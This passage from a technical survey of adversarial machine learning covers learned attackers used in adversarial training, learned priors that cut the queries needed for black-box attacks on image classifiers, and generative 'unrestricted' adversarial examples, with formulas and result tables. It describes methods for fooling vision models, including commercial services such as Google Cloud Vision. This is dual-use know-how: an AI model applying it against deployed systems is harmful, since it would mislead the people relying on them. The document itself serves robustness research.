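where $r$ is random Gaussian noise and the search adjusts the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ at every pixel. This takes nearly five times as long as PGD training. The amortised version trains a generator to output $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and takes only about half as long as PGD training. The generator receives the image, the loss gradient there and the loss gradient at an FGSM example. A second amortised version feeds random noise into the generator and lets it output the perturbation directly. This distribution has no formula for its entropy, so another network tries to recover the noise from the perturbation. The better it can do this, the higher a lower bound on the entropy.

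The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an image counts as safe only if the classifier labels it correctly under all six attacks that Dong, Deng and colleagues ran.

| Attack used in training | Clean | FGSM | 100-step PGD | All six attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 93.8% | 79.9% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| PGD | 86.9% | 58.3% | 49.4% | 48.3% |
| ADT, separate search | 86.9% | 60.4% | 51.7% | 50.6% |
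| ADT, amortised $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | 87.8% | 62.4% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| ADT, amortised with noise input | 88.0% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 49.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method, retrained | 88.2% | 65.5% | 47.1% | – |

Amortisation lowered ADT's robust accuracy by less than one point and made training roughly ten times faster. Dong, Deng and colleagues suspect that the generator lacks the capacity to learn a good distribution for every image. The three classifiers trained against a generator also lose more accuracy between FGSM and 100-step PGD (11 and 14 points for amortised ADT, 18 for the retrained method) than the one trained on PGD examples (9 points). The larger drops could be a mild form of the weakness that ruined the FGSM-trained classifier.

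Increasing $\lambda$, the weight on the entropy term, generally made the perturbations more varied and the classifier more robust, but too large a value reduced robustness. Some of ADT's advantage depended on the baseline. A PGD-trained model with early stopping and better-chosen weight decay reached 54.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 54.6% and 54.4% for the two amortised versions of ADT.

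### Learning where to start

Later methods gave the network a smaller part of the attack. FGSM-SDI, from Jia and colleagues, learns only the starting point for an FGSM step. A small three-layer generator receives the image $x$ and the sign of its loss gradient, $s$, and outputs a starting perturbation $\eta=\epsilon g_\theta(x,s)$. The attack then computes

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_w(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big),$$

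where $\alpha$ is the step size. The final step always uses the classifier's current gradient, so the attack can adapt to a weight update even if the generator hasn't. The generator trains to raise the loss after this step, but it updates only once for every 20 updates of the classifier. More frequent updates made training slower and the classifier less robust.

The results below use AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The "best" classifier is the saved version with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

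| Attack used in training | Best classifier | Final classifier | Training time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM, random start | 37.1% | 0.0% | 51 min |
| Two-step PGD | 44.5% | 44.1% | 77 min |
| FGSM-SDI | 48.5% | 47.9% | 83 min |
| Four-step PGD | 45.1% | 44.6% | 119 min |
| Ten-step PGD | 48.7% | 48.9% | 265 min |

FGSM-SDI nearly matched ten-step PGD in less than a third of the time. The result was similar with a larger classifier, where FGSM-SDI reached 51.2% after 533 minutes and PGD reached 51.7% after 1,914.

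The comparison with two-step and four-step PGD is less convincing. Jia and colleagues set the step size to $\epsilon/2$ for two steps and $\epsilon/4$ for four, so a pixel can reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. Larger steps might have produced stronger training examples and reduced FGSM-SDI's lead. The training schedule matters too. With a shorter, cyclic learning-rate schedule, FGSM with a random start didn't collapse and reached 42.9% in 15 minutes. FGSM-SDI reached 46.2% in 23 minutes, and ten-step PGD reached 46.8% in 71 minutes.

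An ablation again shows how much the attacker depends on the gradient. When the generator received only the image, the best classifier reached 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and the final one 0.0%, even though each attack still ended with an FGSM step. Using only the gradient's sign as input gave 44.3%, and using both inputs gave 48.5%.

### Learning the attack's settings

*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a strategy network to choose the settings for PGD, which generates the whole perturbation. For each image, the network picks a perturbation budget of 3 to 15 brightness levels, a step size of 1 to 6 levels, and 3 to 15 iterations. PGD then attacks the current classifier with these settings.

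The choices are discrete, so ordinary backpropagation can't train the strategy network. LAS-AT uses REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that samples a choice $a$ and changes the network's weights along

$$R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a\mid x),$$

where $p_\theta(a\mid x)$ is the probability of that choice and $R$ is its reward. Choices with higher rewards become more likely relative to the others. The reward has three parts:

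$$R=L_{\text{attack}}-2L_{\text{PGD}}-4L_{\text{clean}}.$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the classifier's loss on the new adversarial example. The program computes the other two losses after a trial update of the classifier on that example. $L_{\text{PGD}}$ is the updated classifier's loss on examples from a standard PGD attack, and $L_{\text{clean}}$ is its loss on clean images.

Suppose the first choice of settings gives losses of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.6, in that order, and the second gives 1.8, 1.2 and 0.5. Their rewards are $-2.9$ and $-2.6$, so the network learns to prefer the second choice. Its attack is weaker, but it earns the higher reward because the classifier learns more from it. This partly avoids the problem with $J$, because defeating the chosen attack now has little effect on the reward if standard PGD still succeeds.

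The extra terms improved accuracy only slightly. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 49.1% under AutoAttack with $L_{\text{attack}}$ alone and 49.9% with all three terms. LAS-AT can also work with existing improvements to adversarial training, such as TRADES, which balances clean and robust accuracy, and AWP, which perturbs the classifier's weights during training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack without and with LAS-AT.

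| Base method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD training | 51.7% → 53.6% | 27.9% → 29.0% | 13.8% → 16.7% |
| TRADES | 53.4% → 54.2% | 25.9% → 28.1% | 12.3% → 14.1% |
| AWP | 53.9% → 55.5% | 28.9% → 30.8% | 17.3% → 18.4% |

All nine results improved, by about 1 to 3 points. But training a ResNet-18 takes 365 minutes with LAS-AT and 261 with PGD, so LAS-AT loses the speed that first made learned attackers attractive. It also lets PGD use almost twice the test budget of 8, and late in training it mostly chose large budgets, so some of the gain may come from larger perturbations. Jia and colleagues report that LAS-AT did better than a random search over the same settings, so the learned choices probably helped too.

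In 2022, this approach was competitive with the strongest published models. The leading CIFAR-10 model trained without extra data had 57.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a network of the same design trained with LAS-AT and AWP reached 57.6%. On CIFAR-100, the same combination reached 31.9%, compared with 30.2% for the previous best.

### Retests with AutoAttack

FGSM-SDI and LAS-AT came after AutoAttack, so their developers used it from the start. Earlier methods were tested mainly with PGD and similar attacks, which can miss perturbations when a classifier masks its gradients. Croce and Hein retested the classifiers of Jang and colleagues with AutoAttack, and the table compares them with the PGD-trained classifiers of Mądry and colleagues.

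| Classifier | Dataset | First reported | AutoAttack | Change, in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jang and colleagues | MNIST | 94.61% | 87.99% | −6.62 |
| PGD training | MNIST | 89.62% | 88.50% | −1.12 |
| Jang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 37.40% | 34.95% | −2.45 |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% | −3.00 |

On MNIST, training with the learned attacker had appeared to beat PGD training by 5 points, but its classifier was half a point worse when retested with AutoAttack. Nearly all the extra failures came from Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses random search instead of gradients. The classifier's accuracy was 88.0% under Square Attack and 93.6% under the best gradient-based attack. Square Attack was also the strongest attack on most of the other MNIST models, but its lead was largest on this one. The classifier may therefore have masked its gradients to some extent.

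On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained against the learned attacker lost slightly less accuracy under attack than the PGD-trained one. Its robust accuracy was lower, but this may have little to do with the learned attacker, because the classifier's clean accuracy was also much lower, at 78.9% compared with 87.1%.

Independent AutoAttack results for ADT are hard to find, but two other classifiers allow a rough check. Dong, Deng and colleagues ran their six attacks on the CIFAR-10 model released by Mądry and colleagues and measured 44.9% robust accuracy. On a model trained by feature scattering, another defence, they measured 37.4%. AutoAttack gave 44.0% and 36.6% on what appear to be the same models. If the six attacks overestimated ADT's robustness by a similar amount, its two amortised versions would have about 49% robust accuracy and keep most of their lead over PGD training.

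The highest accuracy reported for any learned attacker discussed here is much less reliable. Jiang and colleagues also combined their gradient-reading attacker with adversarial interpolation training, which changes an image's features and softens its label. They reported 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD and 73.5% under another 100-step attack. Croce and Hein later tested a model trained with interpolation but without the learned attacker, and measured 36.5% accuracy, compared with the 68.7% originally reported. The learned version may well have the same weakness, since it uses the same training method and changes only how it produces the perturbations.

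## Learned priors for attacks that query the victim

If a generator's perturbation doesn't transfer to the victim, an attacker who can send images to the victim and read its class scores can search for a better one. A learned prior is a model trained beforehand to guide this search so that it needs fewer queries.

A query attack can't compute the victim's gradient, but it can measure how the scores respond to small changes. It sends the victim the image $x$ and $q$ altered copies, each moved a small distance $\beta$ in a random direction $u_i$, and computes

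$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+\beta u_i)-L(x)}{\beta}\,u_i.$$

The fraction approximates the slope of the loss along $u_i$, so directions that raise the loss get positive weights and those that lower it get negative ones. The attack then moves the image along $\hat g$, much as PGD moves it along the true gradient, and repeats the process.

### Why dimension matters

The estimate captures only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions tried. Suppose these are random, perpendicular and of length 1, and $\beta$ is small enough for the slopes to be exact. In a full set of $d$ perpendicular directions, the squared cosines between the gradient $g$ and each direction add up to 1. Each random direction therefore contributes $1/d$ on average, and

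$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(\hat g,g)\big]=\frac{q}{d}.$$

A 224×224 colour image has $d=150{,}528$, so 50 queries, plus one for the unchanged image, give a typical cosine of about 0.02. For a small step of fixed length, the rise in loss is proportional to this cosine, so the attack makes about 2% of the progress it would make with the true gradient. If the attack instead searches a code of 1,000 numbers, which a decoder expands into a perturbation, the same number of queries gives a typical cosine of 0.22. Reaching 0.22 by searching the pixels directly would take about 7,500 queries.

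However, 0.22 is the cosine with the gradient for the code, and a code can leave out the perturbations that matter. Suppose the decoder is linear and preserves lengths, so that codes of $k$ numbers produce a $k$-dimensional subspace of the pixel space. If that subspace contains a share $s$ of the gradient's squared length, the expected squared cosine with the full gradient is $s\,q/k$. A random subspace contains a share of $k/d$ on average, which gives $q/d$, the same as on the pixels. If the subspace for a 1,000-number code contained 30% of the squared length, the typical cosine would be 0.12, nearly seven times better than on the pixels.

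A learned prior can be a compact code, a probability distribution over perturbations, or a way of adapting to a new victim. Some attacks combine these.

### Codes trained on images and codes trained to attack

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, took their decoder from an autoencoder, a network trained without a classifier to compress and reconstruct ordinary images. They also tried bilinear resizing, which enlarges a small perturbation to the size of the image and needs no training.

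In targeted attacks on Inception v3, AutoZOOM searched over about 3,000 numbers instead of about 270,000 pixel values. It succeeded on all 50 test images, after an average of 14,229 queries with resizing and 13,525 with the learned decoder, about 5% fewer. Without a smaller search space, it didn't succeed within 200,000 queries, so most of the savings came from reducing the dimension rather than from learning the code.

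In one setting on CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM's first successful attack took an average of 259 queries with the learned decoder and 624 with resizing. But AutoZOOM doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, and the decoder's perturbations were larger. Bringing the perturbation below a common size limit took 991 queries with the decoder and 835 with resizing. Tu and colleagues recommend resizing as the practical choice for testing robustness.

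TREMBA uses a decoder trained to attack. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, Huang and Zhang describe two stages:

1. An encoder $E$ turns the image into a code $z=E(x)$, and a decoder $D$ turns the code into a perturbation. The two networks train together to fool one or more surrogates, like any attack generator. The loss keeps rewarding them until a wrong class leads the true class by a raw score of 200, because a larger margin improves transfer.
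2. The attacker freezes both networks and searches the codes against the victim. The search starts at $z=E(x)$ and draws $b=20$ codes $\nu_i$ from a Gaussian distribution around $z$. It decodes each one, adds the perturbation to the image and queries the victim.

If $\ell_i$ is the true class's lead over its nearest rival for code $\nu_i$, the search updates $z$ by

$$z\leftarrow z-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\ell_i\,\frac{\nu_i-z}{\sigma^2},$$

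where $\sigma$ is the spread of the Gaussian and $\eta$ is the step size. On average, this moves $z$ toward codes that reduce the lead. The search repeats until the attack succeeds or runs out of queries. Targeted attacks use the target class's score in the loss and need a separate generator for each target.

For ImageNet, the encoder reduces a 224×224 image to a code of about 1,600 numbers. A gradient estimated from twenty queries then has a typical cosine similarity of 0.11 with the true gradient with respect to the code, compared with 0.01 when the estimate is made over the pixels.

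Huang and Zhang compared TREMBA with NES (natural evolution strategies), which runs the same kind of random search directly on the pixels, and with NES started from a PGD image made on the surrogates. The table averages results over four ImageNet victims, with tench (a fish) as the target class, a perturbation budget of 8 brightness steps and a limit of 50,000 queries. The averages count each failed image as 50,000 queries, but include only enough failures to match the success rate of the best attack.

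| Attack | Untargeted, average queries | Targeted, success | Targeted, average queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NES | 1,072 | 95.5% | 12,379 |
| NES, starting from PGD | 710 | 96.7% | 8,398 |
| AutoZOOM | 4,430 | 27.8% | 39,298 |
| TREMBA | 126 | 98.1% | 1,098 |

AutoZOOM did worse than searching the pixels, even though it searched a smaller space. Shrinking its code to 512 numbers cut its untargeted success rate further, from about 95% to between 64% and 72%. These results agree with the linear example, in which a code has to include useful perturbations as well as be small. Training a decoder to reproduce photographs does not ensure that its code includes those perturbations.

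TREMBA beat a version of NES that started from a PGD perturbation, although both used the same surrogates. Some of its lead may come from a better starting point, because perturbations from generators often transfer better than those from PGD. One could measure the value of the latent code itself by starting a pixel search from TREMBA's first perturbation.

### Distributions over perturbations

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, used a normalising flow, an invertible network $h$ that turns Gaussian noise $z$ into an image $x=h(z)$. Because the network is invertible, the probability density of any image has an exact formula:

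$$\log p(x)=\log p(z)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The determinant accounts for how much the network stretches or compresses space around $z$. Training raises this density on clean images and uses no surrogate or adversarial examples.

To attack an image $x$, AdvFlow computes its latent point $h^{-1}(x)$ and draws samples from a Gaussian near that point. It turns each sample back into an image, brings the image within the budget and queries the victim. It then uses the scores to update the Gaussian's mean, as in TREMBA's search. AdvFlow resembles attacks that search a GAN's latent space for an entirely new image, except that it stays close to the original.

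AdvFlow uses an invertible network, which can't reduce the dimension, so it searches over as many variables as the image has pixel values. But the network makes the changes to different pixels depend on one another and follow the structure of the image, whereas NAttack, a closely related method, adds independent noise to each pixel before bringing the image within the budget.

This makes the adversarial images harder to detect. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained detectors to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones, and scored them on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. On CIFAR-10, one detector scored 98.0% against NAttack but 66.9% against AdvFlow. When AdvFlow used an untrained flow, the same detector scored 99.5%, so the advantage comes from what the flow learns about images. On SVHN, AdvFlow was harder to detect than NAttack for two detectors but slightly easier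 for a third.

AdvFlow isn't query-efficient against ordinary classifiers. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and at most 10,000 queries. The average and median query counts cover only images on which every tested attack succeeded. SimBA, a search without a trained prior, adds or subtracts one randomly chosen pattern at a time and keeps changes that help.

| Attack | Undefended, success | Undefended, queries | Adversarially trained, success | Adversarially trained, queries |
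|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NAttack | 100% | 238 / 200 | 39.0% | 875 / 400 |
| SimBA | 99.99% | 238 / 126 | 35.5% | 463 / 244 |
| AdvFlow | 99.4% | 949 / 400 | 41.2% | 422 / 200 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested three adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, including this one, and got similar results on all three. They suggest that AdvFlow attacks higher-level features, which defended classifiers rely on more.

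CG-Attack, from Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, models the perturbations themselves. Its flow receives the clean image $x$ as an extra input and turns Gaussian noise into a perturbation $\eta$ for that image. Training needs no ready-made adversarial examples. Instead, it defines a target distribution from the surrogate's loss,

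$$p(\eta\mid x)\ \propto\ e^{-\lambda\,\ell(\eta,x)},\qquad \|\eta\|\le\epsilon,$$

where $\ell$ is the true class's lead, or zero once the attack succeeds. With $\lambda=1$, a successful perturbation is $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as one that leaves the true class ahead by 2. The flow trains on randomly sampled perturbations to match this distribution.

The best distribution for the victim will differ somewhat from the surrogate's, so CG-Attack transfers only part of the model. It freezes the network that turns noise into perturbations, but adjusts the mean and spread of the noise using the victim's scores. This assumes that similar mappings work for both classifiers and that the main difference is which noise works best. CG-Attack also limits the search to a smaller set of wave patterns, so its efficiency comes only partly from the learned distribution.

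### Learning from the victim's answers

TREMBA, AdvFlow and CG-Attack start over with each image, so the queries used on one image don't help with the next. AdvGAN's dynamic distillation learns a reusable model of the victim, but training that model takes many queries.

*Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses meta-learning, which trains a model so that it can adapt to a new task from few examples. The paper's method, Meta Attack, trains a network on several surrogates to predict a classifier's loss gradient from an image. During the attack, it queries the victim to estimate the gradient at some pixels, briefly trains the network on these estimates, and then uses the network to predict the gradient at the remaining pixels.

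LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack) instead updates the surrogate by training it on the victim's outputs. In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) built LeBA on SimBA++, which alternates between an iterative transfer attack on a fixed surrogate and a version of SimBA that favours pixels where the surrogate's gradient is large.

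Suppose a query changes the image by $\Delta$ and the victim's probability for the true class goes from $P$ to $P'$. For a small change,

$$g_v^\top\Delta\approx\log P'-\log P,$$

where $g_v$ is the victim's gradient. One pair of queries thus reveals the slope of the victim's output in one direction. LeBA trains the surrogate so that its own gradient $g_s$ gives a similar slope, minimising

$$\big(g_s^\top\Delta-\gamma(\log P'-\log P)\big)^2,$$

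where $\gamma$ corrects for a difference in scale between the two models. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.76, for example, the victim's measured slope term is $-0.051$. If the surrogate predicts $-0.020$ and $\gamma=1$, training makes its prediction more negative. A second loss matches the two models' probabilities.

In attacks on Inception v3, SimBA++ needed 296 queries on average. Matching probabilities alone reduced this to 277, matching slopes alone to 258, and both together to 244. Yang and colleagues also trained the surrogate on 1,000 images, froze it, and attacked 1,000 others. The updates helped with these new images too, reducing the average from 183 queries with the original surrogate to 151.

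MCG, the method in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023), first trains a generator on attacks against many images, treating each attack as a separate task, to learn a distribution of perturbations for each image. One sample from this distribution is an ordinary transfer attack. If more queries are available, MCG runs an existing query attack and uses the victim's responses to update the generator, which shifts the whole distribution toward perturbations that work on the victim.

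### How often one pass is enough

All these methods can still need repeated queries. AutoZOOM's decoder and AdvFlow's flow provide only a search space, Meta Attack's network predicts a gradient, and LeBA's first attempt comes from an iterative attack on the surrogate. TREMBA, CG-Attack and MCG can produce an adversarial image in one pass and query further only if that image fails.

That first image often succeeds. In untargeted attacks with a budget of about 13 brightness steps, TREMBA averaged eight queries against VGG-19. Each search step takes 20 queries, so the attack succeeded on the first query for at least 65% of the images. In CG-Attack's main untargeted test, the median was one query against each of the four CIFAR-10 victims, so the first perturbation worked on at least half the images.

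### Comparison with attacks that need no training

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the random search that AutoAttack includes. The attack needs no surrogate or training images. At each step, it changes a square patch at a random position and checks whether this helps, keeping the perturbation near the budget's limit throughout. The square shape and the large changes are also a kind of prior, but chosen by hand.

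Yang and colleagues ran Square Attack and LeBA on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, with the same $L_2$ budget and a limit of 10,000 queries. LeBA's surrogate was a ResNet-152. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Victim | Square Attack | SimBA++ | LeBA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inception v3 | 99.4% / 352 | 99.2% / 296 | 99.4% / 244 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.8% / 401 | 99.9% / 187 | 99.9% / 179 |
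| VGG-16 | 100.0% / 142 | 99.9% / 166 | 99.9% / 146 |
| Inception v4 | 98.3% / 476 | 98.3% / 420 | 98.7% / 347 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 94.9% / 670 | 95.8% / 555 | 96.6% / 514 |

LeBA needed fewer queries than Square Attack on four victims, but Square Attack was slightly better on VGG-16. LeBA's lead was largest on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as LeBA's surrogate. SimBA++, which doesn't update the surrogate, achieved most of LeBA's average reduction in queries relative to Square Attack.

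Feng and colleagues tested more of the learned priors together, but without Square Attack. The strongest untrained attack in their main untargeted tests was SignHunter, which estimates only the sign of the gradient. The table gives the success rate and average query count, each averaged over four victims, and the range of the four victims' median query counts. The limit was again 10,000 queries, and the average query counts exclude failed attacks. The $L_\infty$ budget was 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and about 13 on ImageNet.

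| Attack | CIFAR-10: success / average / median | ImageNet: success / average / median |
|---|---:|---:|
| SignHunter, no trained prior | 97.7% / 189 / 47–119 | 100.0% / 274 / 48–124 |
| AdvFlow | 98.8% / 951 / 562–862 | 97.7% / 839 / 364–748 |
| Meta Attack | 100.0% / 372 / 153–225 | 95.3% / 306 / 96–167 |
| TREMBA | 96.1% / 114 / 39–66 | 97.9% / 262 / 81–131 |
| CG-Attack | 99.98% / 53 / 1 | 99.0% / 140 / 1–21 |

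CG-Attack clearly needed the fewest queries, but AdvFlow and Meta Attack needed more than SignHunter. On ImageNet, TREMBA averaged only 5% fewer queries than SignHunter and had a lower success rate.

Square Attack might have done about as well as CG-Attack on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it needs 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than SignHunter in untargeted $L_\infty$ attacks on ImageNet. Dividing SignHunter's average here by those factors gives 91 to 152 queries, compared with CG-Attack's 140. This is a rough guess, because the images, victims and settings differ. CG-Attack would probably keep its advantage on images where the first perturbation succeeds.

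The baseline results for SimBA are also inconsistent. Its success rate on the CIFAR-10 VGG network was 68.3% in the untargeted test but 99.5% in the targeted test. Any image that moves from its true class to the target also counts as an untargeted success, so the untargeted rate should have been about 90% or higher, even allowing for the target-class images that the targeted test skipped. SimBA probably ran with poor settings in the untargeted test, which raises doubts about the other baselines too.

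The learned priors also helped less in targeted attacks. For the airplane class on CIFAR-10, CG-Attack averaged 749 queries and SimBA 997, both with success rates above 98%. TREMBA averaged 1,166 queries and succeeded less often.

### When surrogate and victim differ

Most of these experiments, like most transfer tests, used surrogates and victims trained on the same images. Feng and colleagues also split CIFAR-10 in half, training the surrogates on one half and the victims on the other. The halves contained different images of the same classes in one test and different classes in a harder one. The table gives average success rates and query counts over four victims.

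| Attack | Same training set | Different images | Different classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SignHunter | 97.7% / 189 | 99.7% / 162 | 99.5% / 149 |
| AdvFlow | 98.8% / 951 | 95.5% / 1,020 | 94.1% / 1,016 |
| Meta Attack | 100.0% / 372 | 96.6% / 397 | 94.2% / 387 |
| TREMBA | 96.1% / 114 | 93.0% / 184 | 92.8% / 190 |
| CG-Attack | 99.98% / 53 | 99.3% / 100 | 98.7% / 121 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that these differences don't significantly weaken CG-Attack. That is true of its success rate, but its average number of queries more than doubled. SignHunter doesn't use a surrogate, so the drop in its average query counts suggests that the new victims were easier to attack. SignHunter needed 3.6 times as many queries as CG-Attack with the same training set, but only 1.2 times as many with different classes. TREMBA lost its lead over SignHunter in both tests.

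AdvFlow's query counts changed little, as one would expect from a prior that doesn't learn from a surrogate. Dolatabadi and colleagues also found that AdvFlow performed almost the same when its flow was trained on images the victim hadn't seen, or on a similar dataset.

Updating the surrogate does not always help when its architecture differs from the victim's. When Yang and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a VGG-16 surrogate, LeBA averaged 338 queries and SimBA++ 337, although they write that LeBA improved efficiency with every surrogate. Every named victim in these tests is a convolutional network. Generators trained on convolutional surrogates transfer poorly to vision transformers, so their priors may also help less against transformers.

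Defences also reduce the benefit. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, LeBA averaged 355 queries and Square Attack 388. LeBA therefore saved 8%, compared with 31% on the undefended model. SimBA++ averaged 423 queries, more than Square Attack. All three succeeded on more than 98% of images, so this was a weak defence.

Feng and colleagues tested stronger defences, with these success rates and average queries:

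| Attack | Surrogates | Defended CIFAR-10 model | Defended ImageNet model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SignHunter | None | 58.1% / 986 | 60.1% / 1,585 |
| TREMBA | Defended | 56.2% / 1,242 | 51.3% / 3,952 |
| CG-Attack | Undefended | 58.5% / 790 | 63.3% / 1,374 |
| CG-Attack | Defended | 64.3% / 606 | 72.1% / 1,305 |

With undefended surrogates, CG-Attack was only slightly more successful than SignHunter. Its lead was larger only when the surrogate had a defence similar to the victim's, and an attacker may not know to choose such a surrogate. TREMBA did worse than SignHunter even with a defended surrogate.

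Commercial services are the most realistic test, since the attacker knows neither the model nor its training data, but the experiments on them are small. Huang and Zhang allowed 500 queries per image against Google Cloud Vision. TREMBA changed the top label on nine of ten images after an average of eight queries, while NES succeeded on seven and needed an average of 245. Feng and colleagues used the same query limit against Imagga, an image-tagging service, and tried to remove the top three labels it had given each of 20 images. CG-Attack succeeded on 17, SimBA on 14 and TREMBA on 13. With so few images, the difference between CG-Attack and SimBA could easily be due to chance.

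## Generating whole adversarial images

Most of the attacks described so far change an existing image and use a budget or penalty to limit the change. This limit also means the image keeps its true label, because a cat photograph with barely visible changes still shows a cat. An attacker who generates a whole new image has more freedom, but someone has to decide what that image shows.

### Outside the norm ball

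Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people label correctly and the classifier labels wrongly. If $\mathcal O$ is the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ is the label people give and $f(x)$ is the classifier's label, the set of such examples is

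$$\mathcal A_u=\{x\in\mathcal O:\ o(x)\ne f(x)\}.$$

The definition does not require an original image or a measure of distance. It covers successful small perturbations, and even ordinary test images that the classifier gets wrong. It also covers a stop sign that an attacker makes with an unusual font and size, as long as people still recognise it.

Some defences come with a certificate, which is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every image within distance $\epsilon$ of a particular image. The proof does not cover images outside this norm ball. On MNIST, an $L_\infty$ ball with $\epsilon=0.1$ around a handwritten 3 contains only near copies of it. Another person's 3 has strokes in slightly different places, so at least one pixel is almost black in one image and almost white in the other, and the $L_\infty$ distance between them is close to 1.

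The classifier with score $|x_1|-1$ is another example. An image with label $+1$ and $x_1=1.5$ is provably safe under a budget of 0.2, because its score can't fall below 0.3. If people also give the label $+1$ to an image with $x_1=0.5$, the classifier gets that image wrong, even though the certificate for the first image is still valid.

### Searching a latent space

A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. An attacker can search these codes for one whose image fools the victim. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Zhao, Dua and Singh, does this starting from an existing image $x$. The method trains a generator and an inverter, a network that maps images back to codes, and then searches as follows:

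1. The inverter computes the code $z'$ of the original image.
2. The program draws $N$ random codes at distances between $r$ and $r+\Delta r$ from $z'$, generates an image from each, and queries the victim.
3. If every label matches the original one, the program increases $r$ and repeats step 2. Otherwise, it returns the successful code closest to $z'$.

The search needs only the labels that the victim model predicts. Twenty rounds with 100 codes each would take 2,000 generator passes and 2,000 queries for one image. Wiyatno and colleagues report that a second version of the search was four times as fast and about as successful. On handwritten digits, the changes appeared around the strokes instead of at arbitrary positions.

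Moving away from the code of a 3 may eventually produce a genuine 5, and the search also stops if the classifier correctly changes its answer to 5. The search could therefore return an "adversarial" image even for a classifier that agreed with people about everything.

Song and colleagues don't start from an existing image. Their generator $g$ receives a class as well as a code, and it trains with an auxiliary classifier $c$ that checks whether its images belong to the requested class. To find an image that people assign to class $y_s$ and the victim assigns to $y_t$, the search minimises

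$$-\log f(y_t\mid x)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(|z_i-z^0_i|-\epsilon,\,0)-\lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid x),\qquad x=g(z,y_s),$$

where $m$ is the length of the code and $f(y_t\mid x)$ is the victim's probability for the target. The second term keeps the code near a random starting point $z^0$, since otherwise every search for a class might end at the same image. The third uses the auxiliary classifier as a substitute for human readers. Each gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass through all three networks.

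Because the generated images had no originals to supply their true labels, Song and colleagues had five online workers label each one and took the majority vote as the true label. Workers could choose "N/A" if an image looked illegitimate. On real MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the known label 99.6% of the time.

Two MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong, have certificates that limit the success of any perturbation attack with $\epsilon=0.1$ to 35.0% and 5.8%, respectively. The latent search had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% against them.

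These percentages measure different things. A certificate limits the share of existing images that a perturbation can turn into errors. Song and colleagues collected 1,000 images per digit that the classifier had failed to assign to the intended class. Their success rate is the share of those images for which workers confirmed the intended class, so it doesn't measure how often a search failed. The result does show that a classifier with a strong certificate can still make many mistakes on realistic images outside the certified balls. Song and colleagues point out that this doesn't break the defences, whose guarantees don't cover such images.

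Their targeted attacks also worked on adversarially trained classifiers, with success rates of 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN and 91.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the classifier sorted by gender. Untargeted perturbation attacks on the same classifiers reached 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5%. But the MNIST images didn't transfer well. Two undefended networks correctly classified 93% and 95% of the images that workers had confirmed.

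### A "3" that some people read as a "5"

Suppose an attacker requests a 3, the generator draws something between a 3 and a 5, and the classifier labels it 5. If people read the image as a 3, the classifier is wrong. If they read it as a 5, the classifier is right and the generator has failed to draw a 3. If they disagree, the image has no single human label $o(x)$, so the definition doesn't determine whether it is adversarial.

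The search favours such images because making a 3 look more like a 5 raises the victim model's score for 5. The auxiliary classifier counteracts this only to the extent that it labels ambiguous digits as people do.

The problem varies by digit. The workers confirmed the intended label for about 94% of the 3s generated against the two certified classifiers, but for only 48% and 57% of the 1s. Around half of the apparent successes on the digit 1 were therefore failures of the generator.

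The voting rule matters too. The table gives the chance that five workers confirm an image as a 3 if each independently reads it as either a 3 or a 5.

| Share of people who see a 3 | Majority of five | All five |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 99.9% | 77% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 40% | 32% | 1% |

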